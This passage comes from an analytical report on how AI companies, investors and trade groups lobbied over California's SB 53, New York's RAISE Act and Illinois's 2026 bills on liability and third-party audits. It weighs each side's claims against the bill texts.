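| Anthropic | Support if amended; later said benefits probably outweighed costs | Endorsed | Moved to full support |
| OpenAI | Opposed | None registered; sought another way to comply | Softened |
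| Google | Oppose unless amended | None registered | No longer formally opposed |
| Meta | Concerns | None registered | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Officially neutral | None registered | Unclear |
| xAI | Elon Musk said California should probably pass it | None registered | Unclear |
| IBM | Opposed | None registered | No longer formally opposed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | None registered; criticised the law publicly | Kept its objection |
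| CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet | Asked for a veto | Oppose unless amended | Softened |
| Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Asked for a veto | Opposed | Kept their opposition |
| CTA | Supported the veto | Opposed; asked for a veto | Kept its opposition |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the cuts. Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. It approved of the bill's exemptions for smaller companies and its reliance on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The bill would also require what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did voluntarily. Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

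That last argument is commercial as well as ethical. A company that already publishes its safety framework and test results can comply at little cost, and it benefits if rivals can't save money by publishing less. This commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, because the public also loses if competition makes developers more secretive.

SB 53 was closer than SB 1047 to Anthropic's July 2024 proposal. The bill left out the liability for weak protocols that Anthropic had wanted in 2024, but Anthropic didn't ask for it in its endorsement. The company asked for more detail about tests and safeguards and warned that the 10^26 threshold could miss some powerful models. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, although lawmakers had just removed the Attorney General's power to change the bill's scope.

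OpenAI is harder to classify because two accounts of its position conflict, and neither matches what the company wrote while the bill was pending. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* treated the company as a former opponent of SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law in August 2026, the company claimed to have supported it publicly.

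On 11 August 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom. He asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025). He did not mention SB 53 or ask for a veto. OpenAI had announced the previous week that it would sign the EU code, and had committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on testing its models. Under Lehane's proposal, OpenAI could therefore have satisfied California's rules by keeping these commitments.

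Lehane gave substantive reasons for this. He argued that federal agencies could run tests that states could not, because the tests required sensitive information and national security expertise. He also warned that inconsistent American rules would help Chinese developers, who were unlikely to obey state laws. But SB 53 didn't ask California to test models, so the first reason is a weak argument against its disclosure rules. Lehane also proposed no state penalty for a developer that signed the code and then broke it, whereas SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

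In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds called the proposal an attempt at regulatory arbitrage aimed at bills like SB 53. The target seems clear, since Lehane referred to requirements "being contemplated in California". The final bill contained a much narrower version of his idea. It lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own, but only if they are equivalent or stricter.

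OpenAI (2025) also repeated its main argument from 2024, warning of a "patchwork of state rules" in the post presenting Lehane's letter. *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, a round-up of reactions to the new law, quoted Lehane as preferring "clear, nationwide rules" and described him as opposed to California's approach. On this evidence, OpenAI opposed state-by-state regulation and wanted to avoid California's rules, but it did not formally oppose SB 53 as it had SB 1047. The change it sought, however, would have removed most of the bill's force for OpenAI itself.

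Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and IBM registered no position on SB 53. They may still have had opinions, since a company can speak to reporters or lobby privately without registering a position. For Google and IBM, which had formally opposed SB 1047, this is a modest sign of softening, though they may have let trade associations oppose the bill for them. BSA, which opposed SB 53, listed IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, but membership alone doesn't show agreement. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while TechNet, which had counted the company as a member in 2024, still opposed the bill unless it was amended.

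### The trade associations

Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright. Both had signed the joint letter from NetChoice (2024) and others asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. None of that letter's other six signatories registered opposition to SB 53.

Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047 from the start, telling senators in March 2024 that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation" (Chamber of Progress, 2024). In July 2025 the association argued that SB 53's idea of catastrophic risk was vague and that its protocols would make companies plan for speculative misuse. It also argued that published reports could reveal business secrets or weaknesses in models, and that the uncertainty could drive AI development out of California.

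Chamber of Progress criticised SB 53 for a $100 million threshold for computing costs, but the text amended on 8 July had no cost test and instead set the threshold at 10^26 operations. CTA also criticised measuring computing by cost in its August letter, and wrongly told Newsom that New York's pending RAISE Act would require third-party audits.

Audits were CTA's main specific complaint about SB 53 and one of BSA's five concerns. Both groups were still listed as opponents in September, but the committee warned that associations might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. Removing the audits could not have fully satisfied either group, because CTA thought regulation this broad should be federal and BSA also preferred a national law. BSA also wanted rules for high-risk uses of AI instead of rules for models, since the same model might support a hospital or suggest a recipe.

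CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association took the position "oppose unless amended" on SB 53. All four were among the 14 groups that signed CalChamber's 2024 veto request. Of the other ten signatories, only the Silicon Valley Leadership Group was on the SB 53 list, so the formal opposition had shrunk considerably.

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) changed its argument between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it told Newsom that these were "global issues warranting federal solutions" and objected to "regulating the technology itself". In the 2025 letters, as the committee printed them, its coalition asked for "a risk-based framework for all frontier models" and did not ask California to leave the subject to Congress. Such a framework would itself regulate the technology and could have covered more developers than SB 53 did.

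The coalition made nearly the same complaint about size as before, calling a threshold based on computing power both too broad and too narrow. It could now cite the working group, which had indeed cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. But the complaint was still hard to reconcile with the coalition's 2024 warning that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups.

The coalition asked for much less on modified models in 2025. In 2024 it had protested that developers would be liable for harm from models that others had altered. Now it wanted the bill to state that a developer's duties didn't extend to models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. This mattered less because SB 53 created no new liability for harm, but the request was sensible, since a developer can't easily report on a model it no longer controls. The complaints about "kill switches" and checks on cloud customers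 disappeared because SB 53 required neither.

The coalition's newer objections concerned secrecy, whistleblowers and enforcement. It quoted the working group's advice to be careful about disclosing specific vulnerabilities to argue against requiring large developers to send summaries of internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services. Those summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so the advice has little bearing on them. The coalition had a stronger argument when it said that the office would have to protect the summaries from hackers.

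The coalition's position on whistleblower protections hardened. In July it asked for safeguards against abuse. In September, after lawmakers had narrowed the protections, it argued that California didn't need special rules for AI companies at all. It noted that existing protections were "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal", but the working group had wanted protections to extend beyond illegal actions.

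Even so, the coalition no longer called the bill unfixable. It thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and asked for changes that lawmakers could have made without abandoning SB 53.

### Andreessen Horowitz and the sponsors' reply

Andreessen Horowitz kept its objection to regulating AI development. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had urged California to punish misuse under existing law, and Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, made a similar case against SB 53. In remarks quoted by *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, he accepted that states had "an important role in regulating AI" but said they should target harmful uses through consumer protection and similar laws, and "not dictate how technologists build technology". He also said SB 53 put start-ups at a disadvantage.

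Before McCune argued that SB 53 would dictate to developers, the bill's sponsors had rejected that criticism. In a letter printed in the committee's July analysis, the Secure AI Project and its allies wrote that the bill set no specific technical standards and only required companies to be transparent about their approaches. This is mostly right, but a large developer must also follow the framework it publishes.

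The sponsors also claimed that the bill would not burden smaller companies. That claim became a slight overstatement in September, when amendments gave smaller frontier developers some light duties. Still, McCune's claim about start-ups is hard to reconcile with a law whose heaviest duties fall on their largest competitors.

The sponsors' reply leaves open whether states should regulate models at all. American Innovators Network's *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025) supported the goal of transparency but objected that rules "at the model level" could produce 50 different state regimes. Shorter disclosures or smaller fines would not have resolved that objection.

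McCune's alternative, a law against harmful use, has its own weakness for catastrophic risk. It would let the state punish a person who misuses a model, but it wouldn't require the developer to disclose beforehand what it knows about the danger. Encode and its allies compared the situation to the early years of social media, when policymakers failed to see the harm coming. The comparison explains why they wanted disclosure before anyone had been hurt, though it doesn't prove that AI will follow the same course.

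## The campaign over New York's RAISE Act, 2025–2026

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The companies and trade groups that fought it that summer were therefore opposing the strict version, which banned the release of unreasonably risky models. They also had plenty of time to oppose it, because a New York governor's deadline for acting on a bill starts only when the bill reaches her desk, and Hochul used nearly all the time available, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

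In May, before the vote, eight organisations and one individual signed a letter published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. They objected to yearly independent audits and to fines that rose with a developer's computing budget and headcount. Legislators then dropped the audits and set fixed maximum fines. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, two of the bill's four main requirements were gone by the time it passed. Three signatories still asked Hochul for a veto: NetChoice and CCIA, both on 17 June, and Chamber of Progress.

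### The start-up campaign

The American Innovators Network (AIN), a coalition of AI start-ups and venture capital firms including a16z, ran the most visible campaign. AIN began in June with a memo against RAISE and two other AI bills, and planned to spend six figures on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*.

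Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported from state records that by October AIN had signed contracts with lobbying firms worth more than $250,000 for the year. One contract promised "hyperlocal activation services", which meant recruiting New Yorkers to "champion responsible AI" and mobilising others through petitions and social media. AIN had also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising since the start of June. It spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against RAISE, which appeared more than 6 million times, and between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook ads, which appeared about 2 million times. The contracts and some of the ads also concerned other bills, so these figures overstate what AIN spent on RAISE alone.

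AIN also sent text messages to New Yorkers in the weeks before Hochul's deadline. Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, told San Francisco Public Press that the ads and texts claimed the act would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate".

In *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, the American Innovators Network argued that the bill counted all of a company's costs over its lifetime, including research, toward the $100 million threshold, so "every startup will eventually be covered". It added that the bill applied to distilled models, which are smaller, cheaper models trained using a large one to have similar abilities, even if they cost only $5 million.

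But the bill's duties applied only to a "large developer", which the law firm Alston & Bird summarised as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. AIN was right that the total accumulated over the years. However, a model trained from scratch counted as a frontier model only if it cost over $100 million by itself, and spending on other models did not count towards the total, so a start-up could train ordinary models for decades without getting closer to the threshold.

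The $5 million rule was also much less alarming than AIN suggested, because it only widened the definition of a frontier model. To be covered by the bill, a developer also had to meet the second test by spending more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million on distilling a frontier model would have had to do so 17 times before the bill applied to it. The second test also weakens the argument of the bill's supporters, who presented the distillation rule as a way to reach the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The rule would have reached DeepSeek only if the company had spent more than $100 million.

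AIN also predicted that more efficient training would bring more organisations over the threshold. This seems backwards, because the threshold was a sum of money and cheaper training would have kept more developers below it.

American Innovators Network's petition *Stop the RAISE Act* warned that "early-stage startups" might have to shut down. That description is hard to square with a company that can spend $100 million on a training run. The petition also attacked two other bills, and the warning may have been more accurate for those. The network could fairly have said that the RAISE Act would cover a few very rich start-ups. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, which appeared to be doing large training runs without revenue.

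### The open-source objection

The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, made a better argument in a letter to legislative leaders on 10 June, two days before the bill passed. Its argument starts from the fact that the developer of an open model doesn't control how people use it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, tighten its filters or withdraw the model, but if it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for the copies other people hold.

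RAISE would nevertheless have required both companies to maintain appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk, including risk from other people's actions. AI Alliance (2025) complained that the bill did not make clear how much misuse a developer should foresee and prevent. If a court later found the risk unreasonable, an open developer would have broken the law with a release it could not undo. A cautious company would keep its largest models closed or forbid New Yorkers to use them. Much of the burden would then fall on businesses that the bill did not regulate, which would have to pay for a closed model or use an outdated free one.

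This was probably the strongest objection to the passed bill, and it doesn't depend on any exaggeration about start-ups. It also explains why a company willing to spend money on safety might still prefer SB 53. But the AI Alliance went too far when it claimed that developers would be liable for scenarios they could not prevent. The ban covered only unreasonable risks, and a developer could argue in court that somebody else was responsible. Supporters could also reply that if nobody can recall an open model, its developer should be more careful before releasing it.

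AI Alliance added some weaker points on its campaign page. It said that reporting unauthorised use of released weights within 72 hours was infeasible, but the bill required a report only when an incident clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. It also repeated AIN's mistake about distillation, claiming that the bill bound anyone who spent more than $5 million on a distilled model.

Two of the AI Alliance's complaints went beyond the release ban and also apply to SB 53. It argued that the amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of danger, since smaller models were already competing with the largest ones. It also thought written safety protocols would create "busy work" without making models safer.

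### The trade associations

In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025), NetChoice argued that the bill would add to a patchwork of state laws, blame developers for other people's misuse, rest on vague standards, slow innovation and violate the First Amendment. On misuse, it compared a developer to a car manufacturer, which nobody holds liable when a driver speeds. The comparison does little to support NetChoice's case, because governments require manufacturers to meet safety standards before they sell a car.

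The First Amendment objection matters most for comparing the bills. Hedger argued that requiring a company to describe how it will reduce the risk of critical harm forces it to speak about its product's possible harms. He cited *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 federal appeals decision about a California law that required businesses to give opinions on the potential harms of their websites. That court's decisions do not bind courts in New York. But if Hedger's argument is right, it threatens SB 53 at least as much as RAISE, since SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish information.

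Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale", according to Transformer. It and the other signatories of the May letter had also objected that New York would become a de facto national regulator and set a precedent that could chill innovation across the country. They preferred rules against specific misuses of AI. Shorter reports or lower fines would not have addressed either point.

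CCIA concentrated on misuse and open models. CCIA (2025) warned that developers would face lawsuits over uses they had neither caused nor intended, although the act ruled out private lawsuits under its own provisions. CCIA's blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, later published a more careful version of this argument, *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze*, by Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu. Ebers complained that RAISE placed every duty on the original developer and none on the companies that modify or deploy a model, whereas the EU's AI Act divides duties among them. A company that strips out a model's safety features can create a risk that the original developer did not. Ebers also accepted that the law should require some precautions of developers, such as adversarial testing, but he wrongly described the act as mandating perpetual audits.

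The local trade group Tech:NYC also opposed the bill, though it called the bill well-intentioned. On 18 June, Tech:NYC (2025) warned that RAISE and several other bills would "squander" the state's position as a leader in AI.

### What the developers said

Anthropic criticised RAISE in June, three months before it endorsed SB 53. Its co-founder Jack Clark called the bill "overly broad/unclear" in a thread on X and complained that the state might penalise a developer for a deficient safety plan without first letting it correct the plan, as Dazed reported. He also thought 72 hours was too short for reporting loosely defined incidents, and that multi-million-dollar fines for technical violations were "a real risk to smaller companies". He wanted state bills to stick to transparency and preferred a single national rule.

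Bores answered that the bill covered only companies spending over $100 million on training, that financial firms already report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations. He was right that the bill did not cover smaller companies, but Clark was right that it allowed large fines even when no harm had occurred. Clark's worry about a deficient plan was also reasonable, because RAISE let the state judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough.

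a16z was much less restrained. Anjney Midha, the partner who had complained of feeling blindsided by SB 1047, called RAISE "yet another stupid, stupid state-level AI bill".

Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in December that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had concentrated their New York lobbying spending on bills like RAISE. Neither company seems to have taken a public position under its own name when the bill passed or when Hochul signed it, and the spending alone doesn't show whether they wanted a veto or a rewrite. OpenAI also appears to have made no public statement about the bill in June.

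Bores told Transformer that he had given the leading AI companies an early draft of the bill in 2024 and a second one that December, and that some groups had responded with "very substantive engagement". But he said venture capital groups in California had declined to exchange edits and later became some of the biggest spenders against the bill. He named no firms, but Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) identified two that backed the push for a veto, a16z and Y Combinator.

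This is the sponsor's account, and it closely resembles Wiener's complaint about the same two firms in 2024. Neither firm appears to have answered it publicly. AIN's June memo urged lawmakers to revise the bills, but a public memo isn't the same as proposed wording. *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*, by Aarons, Blau and colleagues, contains an offer from a group of investors to help lawmakers write AI safety legislation. The investors were New Yorkers, however, so their offer is weak evidence of what the Californian firms did.

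### Hochul's rewrite

By autumn, California had enacted SB 53, a milder law that opponents of RAISE could cite. In November, NetChoice and AIN were still pressing Hochul to reject RAISE outright, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that AI companies and start-ups had instead been urging changes that would bring the bill closer to SB 53.

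In the second week of December, Hochul sent the legislature a version of the RAISE Act that replaced its entire text with SB 53's, almost word for word. Lapowsky broke the story in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, citing two sources who had read the edits. The proposal dropped the release ban, the computing-cost test and the distillation rule, and adopted SB 53's lower fines and narrower definition of an incident. One source saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill. That is only a slight exaggeration, because SB 53 already bound the same large developers, and the main practical change would have been that New York's Attorney General could punish them too.

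The sponsors won back some of what they had lost. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) listed the 72-hour deadline, the new oversight office and a duty to report when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Developers must also explain how they "handle" each risk; Hochul's draft had used the word "approach". The sponsors did not recover the release ban, the computing-cost test or the distillation rule.

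Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said that it proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling". Both claims are narrowly true, but the 72-hour deadline is much weaker than in the original because the new definition of an incident excludes most near misses. San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions taken from SB 53 were about 95% identical to California's text. Gounardes told the newspaper that he had failed to persuade Hochul's office to depart from California's approach.

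### Why she did it

Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum that the original bill was too vague, and she also wanted New York's law to match California's. On 22 December she said that "having some consistency with California" made "all the sense in the world" while Washington offered no leadership, according to WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence as Gov. Hochul signs stack* (2025). Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*, wrote that she had given no public explanation for the shift. This is too strong, but consistency alone doesn't explain why she rejected a stricter New York law, since companies could have complied with both that law and SB 53.

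The sponsors blamed pressure from industry. In the second week of December, Leading the Future, a super PAC funded partly by a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. In an interview quoted by Fox News, Bores called the advertisements "a message to the governor", and one of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the super PAC had "scared" Hochul. Hochul's spokesperson replied that donations did not affect her decisions.

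People on both sides of the bill helped Hochul raise money. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in October that brought in nearly $250,000 for her re-election. Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, and Ron Conway, an investor who backed Leading the Future, helped her raise funds in San Francisco, according to a *New York Times* report cited by San Francisco Public Press.

Ordinary lobbying is the best-supported explanation for Hochul's proposed rewrite. WAMC reported that lobbyists pushed her to remove the release ban and that she agreed. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that tech lobbyists negotiated changes by arguing that companies needed uniform state laws. This fits Hochul's stated reason, since she may have found that argument convincing. The theory that the super PAC frightened her is weaker. Its advertisements began in the same week as her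 proposal, so they had little time to cause a complete rewrite, although the group had announced its plans to oppose Bores in November. The theory also relies on an anonymous guess and on Bores, who was the target. Hochul had blocked earlier attempts to restrict AI, according to Bloomberg Tax, so she may not have needed much persuading.

Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of RAISE's wording to SB 53's during negotiations, and that Hochul's proposal went further than the group had asked. Tech:NYC declined to comment, and it is not known which wording it preferred. If the sources were right, Hochul was not simply adopting the local industry's draft. She may have been listening to the AI companies that wanted SB 53 copied, or valued matching California more than the local lobby did.

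### Whether the new text changed anyone's mind

The rewrite met many of the specific complaints about the passed bill, but it could not meet the objections to state regulation in general.

| Objection to the passed bill | Raised by | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Developers may not release a model if the risk is "unreasonable", a term the bill leaves undefined | AI Alliance, NetChoice | Ban removed |
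| Developers must guard against other people's misuse | AI Alliance, NetChoice, CCIA | Duty to have "appropriate safeguards" removed; developers must still publish a framework and follow it |
| The definition of an incident is too broad | Anthropic | Narrowed |
| 72 hours is too short for reports | Anthropic | Kept |
| Fines are too high | Anthropic, AIN | Cut from $10m and $30m to $1m and $3m |
| The bill would burden start-ups | AIN, Chamber of Progress | Main duties and safety fines apply only above $500m in revenue |
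| Computing power is a poor measure of risk | AI Alliance | Threshold of 10^26 operations kept |
| Describing possible harms is compelled speech | NetChoice | Disclosure duties kept |
| States should not each write their own rules | NetChoice, AIN | New York still has its own law, but it closely follows California's |

Tech:NYC changed its position the most. On the day Hochul signed the act, it thanked her and called alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" (Tech:NYC, 2025). Samuels had already argued that copying SB 53 would help create a de facto national standard. The May coalition had complained about New York becoming a national regulator, but Tech:NYC was apparently willing to accept a shared standard if it was California's.

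Anthropic also went from criticism to support. Clark's worry about deficient plans mostly no longer applied, because the new text requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework but sets no standard for its quality. It also lowered the fines and defined incidents more narrowly. According to Andrews, Anthropic and OpenAI both told the *New York Times* that having similar laws in two large states helped. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said that the two laws "should inspire Congress to build on them".

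OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the New York law "a real step towards forging a national standard", but repeated that OpenAI would prefer a federal law. He was warmer about it than he had been about SB 53, when he opposed California's state-level approach. By then, OpenAI had little to lose by supporting RAISE, because it already had to comply with SB 53, and opposing the rewrite could only have risked bringing back the stricter original.

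The American Innovators Network (AIN) softened its position only partly. In the *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, its executive director, Vanessa Day, thanked Hochul for amendments that recognised "the unique needs of Little Tech" and said that AIN shared the act's aim of transparency, but she still objected to "a growing patchwork" that small developers would have to navigate. This complaint is strange because the act's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and most of its text comes from another state's law. Phillips-Robins and Singer argued, by contrast, that the two states had harmonised their rules, so developers did not yet face the extra burden that supporters of federal preemption had predicted.

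NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, CCIA and the AI Alliance do not appear to have withdrawn their objections or said whether the new text satisfied them. Their silence is hard to interpret because the new text removed the release ban, the basis for the AI Alliance's best argument, but did not address NetChoice's argument about compelled speech.

The sponsors introduced the chapter amendment in January 2026. San Francisco Public Press reported that the original act would take effect unless the amendment became law by 19 March. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March. If the reported deadline was correct, the original act, which the industry had fought for nine months, was briefly law in New York.

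In November 2026 the state opened a portal where large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. The new office will oversee them, and a research centre at Binghamton University will help review their safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. New York may take action against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to say how.

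## New state bills in 2026: liability limits, audits and evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI gave up little by supporting New York's rewritten law, so it is hard to tell whether they liked the text or had just stopped fighting it. The 2026 state bills are a better test of the companies' views because they differed more from one another. One would have protected developers from lawsuits over catastrophes, while others brought back the outside checks that lawmakers had cut from SB 53 and RAISE.

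### SB 3444 and liability for mass harm

State Senator Bill Cunningham of Illinois filed SB 3444 on 4 February. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" caused by its frontier model if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. According to Quartz (2026), these harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and a criminal's use of AI to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

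Under SB 3444, a careless developer would not have to pay for certain harms. The bill defined those harms using the same figures, 100 people and $1 billion, that RAISE as passed had used to define the harms developers had to guard against.

Suppose a developer skips a safety test that any careful company would have run, and someone then uses its model for a cyberattack on hospitals that kills 200 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims' families can sue and argue that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under SB 3444, they would have had to show that it acted intentionally or recklessly, and recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. If the developer was only careless and had published the required documents on its website, it would have owed them nothing. If the same attack had killed five people and done little damage, the developer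 could still have been liable, because the protection covered only disasters.

SB 1047 would have let the state punish this kind of carelessness, while SB 53 left negligence law unchanged. SB 3444 would have left victims of a catastrophe worse off than having no law. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the bill had no means of enforcing its safety plan requirement, although a developer that published nothing would have lost its protection from liability.

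OpenAI backed the bill. A spokesperson said its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The second point hints at the usual argument for limiting liability, that fear of ruinous damages can keep useful products off the market. But most of what OpenAI told Fortune was about transparency and its work with lawmakers in California and New York, which defends the bill's disclosure rules but doesn't explain why developers needed protection from lawsuits.

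Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was a slight exaggeration, since reckless developers would still have been liable. Two legal scholars Munis interviewed were nearly as critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University said intent and recklessness are not the usual standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said developers would get "near total protection" in exchange for a very weak requirement.

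Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261. It would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans, created a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. This fits Anthropic's 2024 position that developers should share liability for a catastrophe if a weak safety protocol contributed to it. Anthropic had since endorsed SB 53, which created no such liability, but it evidently still objected to removing existing liability.

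Under SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, a developer would have counted as meeting the publication requirements if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety rules or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Chris Lehane of OpenAI had asked Newsom for almost exactly these two options in August 2025. The bill would also have lapsed once federal rules covered the same ground, which suited OpenAI because it preferred a national law. None of this shows that OpenAI wrote the bill, but it offered more than Lehane had requested in California. Signing the EU code would only have spared OpenAI some state requirements under his proposal, while under the Illinois bill it would also have helped to protect the company from damages.

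OpenAI later backed away from its support. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that Lehane called the company's blanket support an oversight and said OpenAI had never supported the liability shield. This is difficult to believe, because the shield was the purpose of the bill, and the safety protocol and transparency report were conditions for getting it. Perhaps OpenAI's staff cared mainly about the EU and federal options, but those were also ways to qualify for the shield.

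SB 3444 never received a committee vote. The Senate extended the bill's deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, the day after passing a very different bill.

### SB 315 and yearly audits

That bill was SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, sponsored by Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech. It closely followed the California and New York laws but added a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks that a developer follows its own safety framework. The Senate passed it 52–5, as Shaw Local reported, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

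From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. It must publish a redacted summary of the audit and give the full report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, according to the National Law Review. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to DLA Piper (2026), auditors must be suitably experienced and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, and developers must give them access to all the material they need.

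DLA Piper also described the act as the only AI law in the country that requires third-party audits. New York's legislators took audits out of RAISE before they passed it, but two other accounts differ. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) said that New York required a single audit when a developer first became large enough for its law to apply, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) said that New York had passed an audit requirement and then dropped it.

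Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported Illinois's SB 315, told WIRED that AI companies currently "grade their own homework". Under the bill, an outside auditor checks whether a developer has done what it promised, but the companies still decide most of what they promise. The auditor does not assess whether the promises were good enough or whether the model is safe.

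OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315, although it requires more of them than SB 53 does. Late amendments, made partly at Anthropic's request, clarified who could carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect confidential information. Lawmakers also delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the act gave private citizens no right to sue.

OpenAI had moved further since 2024, when it opposed SB 1047, which also required yearly audits. Its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said that OpenAI still wanted national standards but that the state laws were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach", according to The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). Lehane told WIRED that OpenAI's policy was now to get a series of similar state laws passed. OpenAI was apparently willing to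 accept an audit so that Illinois would pass one too. Lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois had about 20% of the country's population but about 40% of its AI market.

A milder state standard may also suit a large developer if it discourages stricter ones. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois that the question was whether such laws would lead to stronger rules or lock in "relatively modest" ones. OpenAI's support is consistent with either outcome.

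### Whether the trade groups opposed more than the audits

Amy Bos, a vice president at NetChoice, made the most detailed case against the audits. She told a House committee that audits would have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but that nobody had written any for the safety of frontier models and no organization licensed or certified auditors in the field (Bos, 2026, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). She argued that developers would have to hire unqualified auditors to apply undefined standards, or risk a fine. She added that more time wouldn't help, because the bill set up no process for writing the standards.

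Supporters replied that capable auditors already existed. Wisor pointed to small firms that specialise in evaluating AI and to large accounting firms such as Deloitte and KPMG. He also told WIRED that developers might use members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of research organisations that includes METR, which tests what frontier models can do. Didech said lawmakers had looked into whether such firms could do the work before deciding to keep the requirement.

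This is a decent answer to the opponent who, according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues”* (2026), told the committee that the bill "requires companies to hire auditors who don’t exist". It is a weaker answer to the complaint about standards. The missing standards matter more when a developer's commitments are vague. If a developer's framework commits it to testing every new model for help with biological weapons before release, an auditor can look for the test results. If the framework says only that the developer will manage the risk appropriately, the auditor has to decide what "appropriately" means. Ninia Linero of TechNet warned that auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations". She was probably right about vague frameworks, but developers write their own frameworks and can make them more precise.

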